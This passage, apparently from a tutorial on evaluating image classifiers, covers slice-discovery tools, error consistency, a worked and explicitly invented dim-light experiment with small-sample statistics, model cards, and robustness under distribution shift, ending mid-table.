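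3. Domino averages the lists of the pictures in a group, subtracts the average for their most common class, and finds the phrase whose own list is the closest match to what remains.

To test Domino, a method for finding weak slices (groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly), the researchers created 1,235 test cases with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were weak because they were rare in training, had a misleading correlation or had wrong labels. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first correctly named 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlation slices and 39% of the slices with wrong labels.

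These figures measure how many of the planted problems Domino finds. Someone with a list of suggested slices has more need to know how many of them are real, which the figures don't measure. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security. Domino missed nearly two thirds of the planted slices, so a classifier may have weak slices even when Domino suggests none.

On photographs with a misleading correlation, the kind of slice that a background usually creates, one clustering method did worse than sorting them by correct label and predicted label. Anyone can do this sorting in a spreadsheet, so it makes sense to try it first.

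Domino proposes slices but doesn't test them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to suggest what a vision model might be relying on. The program generates or edits pictures to test the idea, then revises it based on the vision model's scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of pictures that should score high and pictures that should score low. An image generator makes the pictures, and if the two groups' scores don't differ enough, the program starts another round.

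In one run, the program first concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. In the new pictures, however, the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so the program changed its hypothesis. Li and colleagues also built 130 artificial models with known dependencies, and report that the repeated rounds improved the program's conclusions. In tests of real models, the program found that a CLIP-type model relied on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

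This program usually stops after two to four rounds, but if no hypothesis passes the check within ten, it returns the one that fitted best, so its conclusion can be unconfirmed. The generated pictures are also not matched pairs, so the finding about classrooms needs a test that changes only the room.

*GH-ESD* (2025), designed mainly for object detectors, adds a statistical check. A language model proposes causes of failure, a vision-language model checks the pictures for them, and the program accepts a cause only if errors become steadily more likely as the cause gets stronger. This would rule out the wooden table as a cause in test set A, but in test set B the program could still attribute errors caused by a dim café to a wooden table.

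The few available counts suggest that most of the causes language models propose for errors fail when tested. Yang and colleagues found that only about 7% of the spurious features that GPT-4o blamed for its own errors passed strict checks by people and with generated images. Newer models may do better, but a proposed cause still needs a test before anyone treats it as a finding.

### Do two classifiers fail on the same images?

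If two classifiers have the same accuracy in dim light, they may fail on the same mugs or on different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures this with error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of images on which the two are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

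κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of images by chance. If they agree in this way on 80% of images, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and a negative value means they agree less often than expected by chance.

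*Beyond accuracy* interprets a positive κ as a sign of similar strategies. In an example with 160 line drawings, CNNs with higher ImageNet accuracy were not more consistent with people.

κ can also be positive because some images are harder for all classifiers. Suppose half of the mugs are in plain view, and both classifiers get all of them right. The other half are so blurred that each classifier gets 60% right, independently of the other. Both are 80% accurate overall, and they agree on 76% of the images, so κ is 0.25 even though the classifiers may work in different ways.

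Comparing several values of κ on the same images is therefore more informative than interpreting one. Two copies of the same network, trained with different random seeds, provide a useful baseline. D'Amour and colleagues found that two such copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the cases where one was right and the other wrong made up at most 16%. With both near the average accuracy of 75.9%, κ must have been at least 0.56. If a CNN and a vision transformer had a κ of 0.3 on those pictures, their errors would differ more than those of two networks that differ only in random seed.

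The accuracies should be similar in all the comparisons, because unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. A classifier that is 90% accurate and one that is 60% accurate must disagree on at least 30% of images, so their κ can't exceed 0.29.

Error consistency also does not depend on which wrong label each classifier gives. If one labels a mug as a bucket and the other labels it as a vase, the image counts as agreement. To find out whether two classifiers share a weakness, a tester should also count how many of their shared errors have the same wrong label.

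## How is a small test run, and how many images does it need?

Suppose a tester has looked through an image classifier's errors and suspects that dim light causes some of them. They can check this with ten objects, a lamp and a camera on a tripod. The test below and its results are invented, but a tester could follow the same steps with real objects.

### An invented test from start to finish

The tester first needs a question specific enough to test with photographs. For example, does dim light make this classifier mislabel household objects that people can still recognise, and does that depend on the object's surface or its background? "Is the classifier robust?" is too vague. *Vision Checklist* (2022) recommends defining the hypothesis precisely before making any test images, so that someone else can repeat the experiment.

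The ten objects are a mug, a mixing bowl, a teapot, a jug, a piggy bank, a vase, a bottle, a bucket, a measuring cup and a coffeepot. The tester photographs each in every combination of these conditions, which gives 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 270 photographs:

| Condition | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface finish | Plain grey film | Wood-grain film | Brick-pattern film |
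| Lighting | Bright | Medium (two stops darker) | Dim (four stops darker) |
| Background | Blank board | Printed photo of a tidy shelf | Printed photo of a crowded shelf |

All three finishes are stick-on film, so the grey one is a control for the wrapping.

Before taking any pictures, the tester writes down three predictions:

1. The classifier will fail more often with the brick pattern than with plain grey.
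2. It will fail more often in dim light than in bright light.
3. Dim light will do more harm in front of the crowded shelf than in front of the blank board.

The tester also lists acceptable labels for the object, and the classifier fails if its first answer isn't on the list. "Cup" might be acceptable for the mug, but the tester has to decide that before seeing the answers.

The camera stays in manual mode, with exposure, focus and colour balance set for the bright level. Some lamps change colour when they dim, so the tester photographs a grey card at each light level. Tape on the table marks where each object stands. The tester changes the light and the backdrop without touching the object, and moves it only to change the film.

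Next, the tester checks that people can still recognise every object. The hardest pictures are probably the 30 in dim light with the crowded shelf. Someone who has already seen the mug in bright light will recognise it more easily in dim light, so each person should see each object only once. Three people can cover the 30 pictures with ten each, and six people can cover them twice. They look at the cropped and shrunken pictures that the classifier will receive. If they can't name an object, the tester raises the dimmest light level and takes those pictures again before running the classifier.

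For every photograph, the tester then records the conditions, the classifier's five highest-ranked answers, its confidence in each, and its confidence in the right class if that isn't among the five. If its confidence that a mug is a mug drops from 95% to 55% when the lighting changes, the answer still counts as correct, but the drop shows that the light had an effect. The tester also records the exact version of the model and how the pictures were cropped and resized.

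The classifier gets 234 of the 270 photographs right, or 87%. The table shows the failures, out of 30 photographs in each cell.

| Lighting | Blank board | Tidy shelf | Crowded shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dim | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The classifier fails on 10 of 90 photographs with the grey film, 12 of 90 with the wood grain and 14 of 90 with the brick pattern. It fails on half of the dim photographs with the crowded shelf, which looks like a strong effect. The strength of the evidence depends on how much these counts could vary by chance.

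### How precise is a failure rate?

The simplest test uses one photograph each of 20 different objects, all taken under the same condition. If the classifier fails on three, the observed failure rate is 15%, but another 20 objects might have given one failure or six. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3.2% to 37.9%. At a true rate of 3.2%, three or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at 37.9%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

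A perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty too. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n images is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier makes no errors on 20 images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 14%, so a classifier that fails on one image in eight could still pass the test. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 images with no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, recommends a formula over the usual shortcut of 3/n because the formula also works for confidence levels other than 95%.

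Many researchers use a simpler interval, f ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is now the observed rate. For 3 failures in 20, it runs from −0.6% to 31%. For no failures, it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the classifier never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals by simulating tests with known answers. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software and runs from 5% to 36% for 3 failures in 20. The exact interval is safe but usually wider than necessary.

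Adding images narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. At the same failure rate of 15%, the Wilson interval is 9% to 24% for 80 images and 11% to 21% for 200. Other measures can need far more images. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found that reliable intervals across 24 medical imaging tasks needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and how it was averaged.

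### McNemar's exact test for pairs

Comparing two conditions takes fewer images when the same objects appear in both. Suppose someone photographs 40 objects once in bright light and once in dim light, with these results:

| | Right in dim light | Wrong in dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Right in bright light | 28 | 9 |
| Wrong in bright light | 1 | 2 |

The 30 objects with the same result in both conditions can't show which condition is harder, so McNemar's exact test uses only the other ten. If the light made no difference, each of these ten would be as likely to fail only in bright light as only in dim light, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability that ten tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to one.

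Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, one has no heads and ten have exactly one, so the chance of at most one head is 11/1,024. A split of nine to one in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this:

p = 2 × 11/1,024 ≈ 0.02

This is fairly good evidence, by the usual threshold of 0.05, that dim light is harder for the classifier. In general, if n objects change and k of them change in the less common direction, p is twice the chance of k or fewer heads in n coin tosses, up to a maximum of 1. At least six objects must change before p can fall below 0.05, because five changes in the same direction give 2/32, or about 0.06.

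The exact test gives false alarms less often than its 5% limit allows. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios in which the two conditions were really equal, and the exact test's false alarm rate never rose above 3.7%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that probability is 10/1,024, so p becomes 0.012. The mid-p test's false alarm rate also stayed below 5% in every scenario. In a small test, the choice of version can change the conclusion. One of their medical examples has a split of seven to one, which gives a p of 0.070 by the exact test and 0.039 by the mid-p test. A tester should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

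Detecting smaller differences takes many more pairs. In the cases that Fagerland and colleagues examined, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference, and about 113 for a 15-point difference. They warn against planning a study from these averages, because the number of pairs required depends heavily on the failure rates.

The p-value doesn't show how large the effect is. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting an interval for the paired difference instead of a separate interval for each condition. In the example, the failure rate rises from 7.5% to 27.5%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The simple formula gives an interval of roughly 6 to 34 points, and the true uncertainty may be larger with so few pairs.

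### Why 270 photographs are not 270 cases

In the first test, each object has three bright–dim pairs in front of the crowded shelf, one for each surface finish. The classifier fails only in dim light in 12 of these 30 pairs, and only in bright light in none of them. McNemar's test on these pairs gives p = 2/2¹², or about 0.0005.

This p-value is much too small, because the pairs aren't independent. Three of the 12 pairs show the same mug. If its handle disappears into the shadows, the classifier may fail on all three finishes for that one reason. Each object should therefore count once, according to whether the classifier fails on it more often in dim light or in bright light. The classifier fails more often in dim light on seven objects, equally often in both on three, and more often in bright light on none. The coin-toss calculation then gives p = 2/2⁷, or 0.016, which is 32 times as large.

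Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate cases. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* illustrates it with two rats, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while treating each rat as one case gives 0.287. In machine learning, *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) shows a comparison that becomes statistically significant only if two readings of the same trained model count as separate results.

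For an overall failure rate, a formula estimates how many independent cases the photographs are worth. If there are n objects with m photographs each, then

effective number of cases = n m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same object. It is 0 if two photographs of one mug are no more alike in their results than photographs of two different objects, and 1 if the classifier gets all photographs of an object right or all of them wrong. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* applies the formula to 20 heart cells from each of ten rats. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 cells are worth about 19 cases. Ten objects with 27 photographs each are also worth about 19 at that correlation, or 75 if it is only 0.1.

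Taking more photographs of the same ten objects would hardly help. If results for photographs of the same object have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of photographs would give only as much information as 20 independent cases. Two photographs each of 40 objects, 80 in total, would give as much as 53. Comparing conditions within each object loses less information, because an object that is hard to recognise is usually hard in both conditions and this cancels out. But dim light may affect some objects more than others, and measuring that variation requires more objects.

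A common way to get an interval from clustered data is to resample whole objects. A program draws at random from the ten objects ten times, allowing repeats, takes all 27 photographs of each object drawn, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) did this with 30 photographs that yielded 270 outputs from three image generators, keeping all the repeated outputs for a photograph together. Marinho (2026), in *Object-independent evaluation of small-data astronomical image classifiers*, applied the same principle to 1,110 telescope files showing only 370 objects.

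The difference can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error of a language model's score on one reading test. With only ten objects, though, resampling may give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that both ordinary resampling and Miller's formula for clustered questions underestimated uncertainty in small tests. Showing the result for each object is a good safeguard, and ten objects need only a short table.

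### Does dim light matter only on busy backgrounds?

The third prediction was that dim light would do more harm in front of the crowded shelf. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another. To measure it, the tester calculates the effect of dim light separately for each background and subtracts:

interaction = (dim − bright failures, crowded shelf) − (dim − bright failures, blank board)

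The table gives the failures for each object, out of three photographs in each condition.

| Object | Blank board, bright | Blank board, dim | Crowded shelf, bright | Crowded shelf, dim | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mixing bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jug | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Piggy bank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
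| Bottle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bucket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffeepot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All objects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 11 |

Dim light adds 12 failures in 30 with the crowded shelf and one in 30 with the blank board, so the interaction is 11 in 30, or 37 percentage points. It is positive for seven objects and negative for none, so p is again 0.016. The tester has to test the difference between the two effects, because effects of similar size can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. A common mistake is to test each background separately and conclude that the backgrounds differ because only one effect is significant.

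Even when there is a real interaction in failures, dim light may still affect the classifier with the blank board. Suppose dim light lowers the classifier's confidence in "mug" from 99% to 90% with the blank board and from 60% to 12% with the crowded shelf. In both cases, the odds in favour of "mug" fall by a factor of 11. Dim light is equally harmful by this measure, but it changes the answer only with the crowded shelf, where the classifier was already unsure. The tester can check for this in the recorded confidences.

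If the tester had changed one condition at a time, starting from a bright picture with a blank board, they would have found almost no effect of dim light here. Testing every combination takes more photographs, but the tester can drop the middle levels and use the time saved for more objects.

### Many comparisons and false alarms

With 27 conditions, a tester could compare the easiest one with each of the other 26. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. The real figure would be lower, because the comparisons share a baseline and the exact test is conservative, but a tester who looks through all 26 for something interesting is still likely to be misled.

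The three written predictions keep the number of comparisons small. The tester can apply the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. No corrected value may be smaller than the one before it.

In the invented test, the predictions about dim light and its interaction with the background each have a p-value of 0.016. For the surface finish, three objects fail more often with the brick pattern and one fails more often with plain grey, which gives a p-value of 0.63. After correction, the values are 0.047, 0.047 and 0.63, so the first two are only just below the threshold. A fourth planned comparison would have raised both to 0.06. These two results also aren't separate discoveries, since most of the extra failures in dim light come from the crowded shelf.

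In Marinho's results, a pretrained ResNet-50 was nine points more accurate than a network built for the task, with a p-value of 0.032. Correcting for the nine planned comparisons raised the p-value to 0.191.

A tester can still look for patterns that nobody predicted. If the vase seems to fail mainly with the wood grain, the tester can check by photographing new vases. Testing new objects also guards against the possibility that the first ten were unusual, which no correction can do.

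### What can a small test establish?

One photograph is enough to show that a failure exists, as long as its label is right and people can recognise the object. If the classifier identifies the mug as a bucket when the lamp dims and as a mug when it brightens, and the result holds over several repeats, the light caused the error for that mug. To narrow down the cause, the tester could brighten the dim photograph on a computer. If the classifier then gets it right, the low pixel values were the problem. If not, noise or lost detail is a more likely cause.

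The test can't measure how often the classifier would fail in use, where the mix of conditions will be different. The failure rate here is 36 in 270, or 13%, but without the dim level it would have been 16 in 180, or 9%. The ten objects also aren't a random sample of what users will photograph. A condition without failures may still be unsafe, because a classifier that gets all ten objects right could have a true failure rate of up to 26%.

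### Model cards

A developer can publish such results in a model card, a document of one or two pages that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* to accompany each released model. The card states the model's version and intended uses, and breaks down its results by factors likely to affect them, such as groups of people, camera settings (aperture, shutter speed and ISO) and surroundings, including lighting. It should give results with confidence intervals for each factor alone and for combinations of factors, so a developer can use it to report the interaction between dim light and a crowded shelf.

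An example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" shows how hard it is to report results for every relevant factor. The card for a program that detects smiles lists lighting, humidity, camera and lens as relevant factors, but reports results only by age and gender, because the test photographs had labels for only those two. Developers who use the format are supposed to explain such gaps.

Google's *Object Detection* card, for a program that finds and labels more than 550 kinds of object, has a similar gap. The card warns that the program may perform worse on night-time, back-lit or side-lit scenes, that it may miss partly hidden objects, and that an object must fill at least 1% of the picture. Its figures cover two test sets and many individual classes. Average precision, which combines how many objects the program finds with how many of its answers are right, is above 70% for cars and animals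 but below 30% for toys, food and some appliances.

The card is useful for deciding whether to use the program for cars or for toys, but it is inadequate for someone with a camera in a dim warehouse. Its warning about light includes no figures, so the loss could be two points or forty, and a user can't tell how dark is too dark. NVIDIA is more specific about size and visibility in its card for a program that detects cars, people, road signs and bicycles. NVIDIA warns of lower accuracy for objects smaller than 20 × 20 pixels or less than 40% visible, which users can check against their own pictures.

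Google's *Face Detection* card comes closer to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. It reports the share of faces found, broken down by face size, angle and how much of the face is hidden, and by perceived age, gender and skin tone, but only for categories with more than 400 faces. If the model finds 93% of 400 independent faces, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reveal any large weakness. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because faces in the same photograph share its lighting and camera. This card, too, includes a warning about poor light but no figure.

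*EvalCards* (2025) criticises model cards for predating today's general-purpose models, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes linking each reported score to records of the test run and the benchmark. Neither of these newer formats would supply a missing lighting test. To add one to the *Object Detection* card, Google could photograph a few hundred objects in both bright and dim light and publish the paired difference, its interval and the light levels used.

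## Do failures in these tests predict failures in use?

A model card's score for dim light helps someone using the classifier in a dim warehouse only if classifiers that fail on the test photographs also fail in the warehouse. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by checking whether the classifiers that perform best on artificially altered images also perform best on ordinary photographs from a new source.

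### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with some change meant to make them more robust and 30 trained on much more data. Some conditions altered images artificially, such as by adding noise, blur or style transfer. Others used unedited images from new sources, including ImageNetV2, a set made by repeating the collection of ImageNet's test photographs as closely as possible.

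More accurate models usually do better on changed images too, so a higher score there isn't necessarily a sign of robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test images and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed ones. β(acc₁) is the accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ typically reach on the changed images. To find β, the researchers converted each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a straight line to the standard models' results.

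Suppose standard models that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on a new test set, and those that score 80% typically score 70%. A new training method raises a model from 75% to 80% on ImageNet and from 63% to 71% on the new set. Seven of the eight points gained on the new set would be expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy, so the effective robustness is one point.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. In one test, a model had to label the hardest of several nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above the trend on average, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s.

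Among standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. On ObjectNet, for example, the trend explained 95% of the variation. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on damaged images, but they compared copies of one network whose ordinary accuracy differed by only a fraction of a point. Taori and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet.

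On the unedited images, few of the methods meant to increase robustness raised a model above the trend. Training on more data sometimes did, but the gains were small. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection showed no gain.

Robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Effective robustness to image damage, such as noise and blur, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

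A blur test may still predict errors on blurred photographs. ImageNetV2 imitates ImageNet's own test set, so it probably contains few badly blurred pictures. Most models were also so close to the trend that there was little variation to predict. Taori and colleagues report similar conclusions for their other natural test sets, but there are exceptions. Training with AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter the training pictures digitally, put a model 11.2 points above the trend on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The same two methods gave no benefit on Baek and colleagues' rephotographed pictures.

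CLIP-type models appeared after this study. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested two of them alongside a vision transformer of about the same size trained only on ImageNet. The table gives each model's accuracy on ImageNet, then the points it lost under three changes.

| Model | ImageNet | Loss on renditions (ImageNet-R) | Loss on Stylized-ImageNet | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
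| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet | 79.7% | 53.2 | 61.4 | 6.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L, OpenAI's data | 76.6% | 6.3 | 61.3 | 3.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L, LAION data | 72.8% | 8.4 | 56.9 | 4.5 |

The CLIP-type models lost far less accuracy on real paintings and sculptures than the other transformer did. Li and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, but higher ordinary accuracy can't explain these smaller losses, because the CLIP-type models were less accurate on ImageNet. One of them lost just as much as the other transformer on photographs redrawn by style transfer, so a tester who had used only these artificial pictures would have missed most of the CLIP-type models' advantage. The captioned web pictures used to train these models probably include many paintings, so ImageNet-R may be a smaller change for them than for a model trained on photographs.

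### ObjectNet

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to everyday use because workers photographed household objects in their own homes with their phones. An app randomly chose which of four rooms each worker should use, how to turn the object and which of three angles to photograph it from, so the set includes unusual views such as chairs lying on their backs. The researchers discarded about 48% of the 95,824 pictures, often because workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object.

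Six CNNs released between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. In a pilot study, seven people were about 95% accurate. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on half of ObjectNet's pictures of these classes raised its accuracy only from 29% to 50%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop in accuracy to the conditions they varied, because accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations and 15 points between viewpoints. However, they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, which creates a gap even if the room makes no difference. Each class has about 41 pictures per room. If a classifier had the same 29% probability of getting each picture right in every room, the best of the four rooms would typically score almost 15 points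 above the worst by chance. Real classes vary in difficulty, which lowers this figure a little. The gap between rooms is therefore weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds, although the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, attributes part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet to the test's set-up. ImageNet photographs usually show one object in close-up, while ObjectNet pictures often contain several objects, only one of which counts as correct. He drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 pictures and ran six CNNs on the boxed areas alone, which raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. But his scores on whole pictures were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues. Compared with theirs, the gain was only 10 to 15 points, which would leave 25 to 35 points of the original drop. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020),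 an earlier version of the analysis, Borji assumed a gain of 30 points and still estimated that at least 15 would remain. Wrong labels and pictures that even people find hard account for some of the rest.

Cropping removes other objects and also makes the labelled one larger, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of clutter alone. The relevant figure depends on the use. An app that has people draw a box around an object is like Borji's test, while a camera that films a whole kitchen is more like the original one. All these scores are for CNNs from 2019 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how current models would do.

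### New camera sites and new hospitals

A camera trap is a camera fixed in the wild that takes pictures when it detects heat or motion. Biologists want to train a classifier on pictures from a few sites and use it at others. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a CNN on 13,553 pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites in the region with a similar mix of species.

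| Input | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The usual test, on new pictures from the known sites, would have predicted fewer than half of the errors at new sites. A background test would also have missed much of the problem. Cropping to the animal removed most of the background but only halved the extra error at new sites, from 22 points to 11. The background doesn't account for all of that reduction, because cropping also makes the animal larger. The remaining 11 points must have causes that are still there after cropping, such as the light, the camera's angle and type, or the scenery close to the animal.

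More pictures from the same sites hardly helped. In a separate run with cropped pictures, training on the full set instead of a quarter of it raised accuracy at new sites from 80.6% to 83.4%. Detectors, which have to mark where an animal is, lost much less performance at new sites. One detector's average precision was 84.8% at known sites and 84.1% at new ones when Beery and colleagues used the most confident detection from each short sequence of pictures.

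To classify animals in camera trap pictures from a new region, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures from that region. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a model designed for moves between regions, using pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

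Hospitals can differ as much as camera sites, and Zech and colleagues studied this problem for pneumonia detection in 2018. In an invented example, a model trains on 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 300 from the first show pneumonia but only 20 from the second. The model could learn to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a tag in the corner of the image, and rate every X-ray from the first hospital as more likely to show pneumonia.

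The test repeatedly pairs an X-ray with pneumonia and one without, both drawn from the combined set, and checks which the model rates higher. If the model ranks X-rays only by hospital and guesses when both come from the same one, it will be right 76% of the time. At a third hospital, it would be right 50% of the time. Scoring the first two hospitals separately would also give 50% and reveal the problem before anyone used the model elsewhere.

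Li and colleagues cite a real case in which COVID diagnosis models became much less accurate without cues such as hospital tags. A test that hides the tags could predict this failure. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that X-ray classifiers can also be brittle when nobody has identified such a cue. In that case, a tester would not know what to hide.

### Does repairing a weakness help?

When a test shows that a classifier relies on the background, a developer can retrain it to rely on the background less. Li and colleagues found that this retraining can make the classifier rely more on something else.

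The UrbanCars dataset was built to study this under controlled conditions. Each picture shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background, and the classifier must classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training set, 95% of the cars have a matching background and, independently, 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for urban cars or a cow for country cars. Only one picture in 400 has both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

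The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50s, calculated from the losses that Li and colleagues report. The last column is also calculated, and shows what the accuracy would be if all four combinations of matched and mismatched cues were equally common. Group DRO, the reweighting method from the Waterbirds experiments, uses labels that show which cues match in each training picture.

| Training | Same mix as in training | Mismatched background | Mismatched object | Both mismatched | Equal mix |
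|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% | 74% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 75% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% | 74% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% | 84% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% | 94% |

With ordinary training, a mismatched background lowers accuracy by 15 points and a mismatched object lowers it by 11, but both together lower it by 69. Testing one cue at a time would therefore have badly underestimated the worst case.

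Group DRO with background labels reduced the accuracy drop from a mismatched background to 4 points but increased the drop from a mismatched object to 27. Overall accuracy would hardly change on images with an equal mix of the two mismatches. The method would still be worthwhile for someone whose pictures have varied backgrounds but the usual objects.

Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, avoided this trade-off. It trains several final layers on the same network, each on pictures altered in a different way, and another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets. The developer has to know in advance which cues need altering.

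Li and colleagues also found a misleading cue in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the test pictures of cartons do. Their ImageNet-W test adds a similar watermark to every ImageNet test picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A large CLIP-type model lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons.

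The gain on cartons is convincing evidence that the models rely on the watermark, because a mark across the object should make it harder to recognise. The overall loss is harder to interpret, because the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Most of the new errors were therefore probably classes other than carton, perhaps because the watermark covered part of the object. A meaningless mark of the same size would be a useful control.

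The Whac-A-Mole effect was much smaller in the repairs on ImageNet. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer with watermarked pictures cut its accuracy loss on ImageNet-W from 25.4 to 5.8 points. Its background gap rose from 5.19 to 5.34 points, a difference of about six pictures out of 4,050. Retraining with varied backgrounds increased the accuracy gained on cartons by adding a watermark from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures out of the 50 in that class. Either increase could easily be chance, so UrbanCars provides much better evidence for the effect than these repairs.

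*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) reports that one change to training can reduce several weaknesses at once. A program cuts the labelled object out of each ImageNet training picture and fills the hole with plausible background. During training, it pastes each object onto a random one of these emptied backgrounds, varying the object's position and size, and mixes the results with the original pictures. In one series of runs, accuracy was 43.0% with objects pasted onto ordinary photographs and 68.7% with emptied backgrounds. Mixing in the original pictures raised it to 81.2%.

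The table shows accuracy before and after the change, and centre bias, which is the average share of accuracy a model loses when the object moves from the centre of a 3 × 3 grid to another cell.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|
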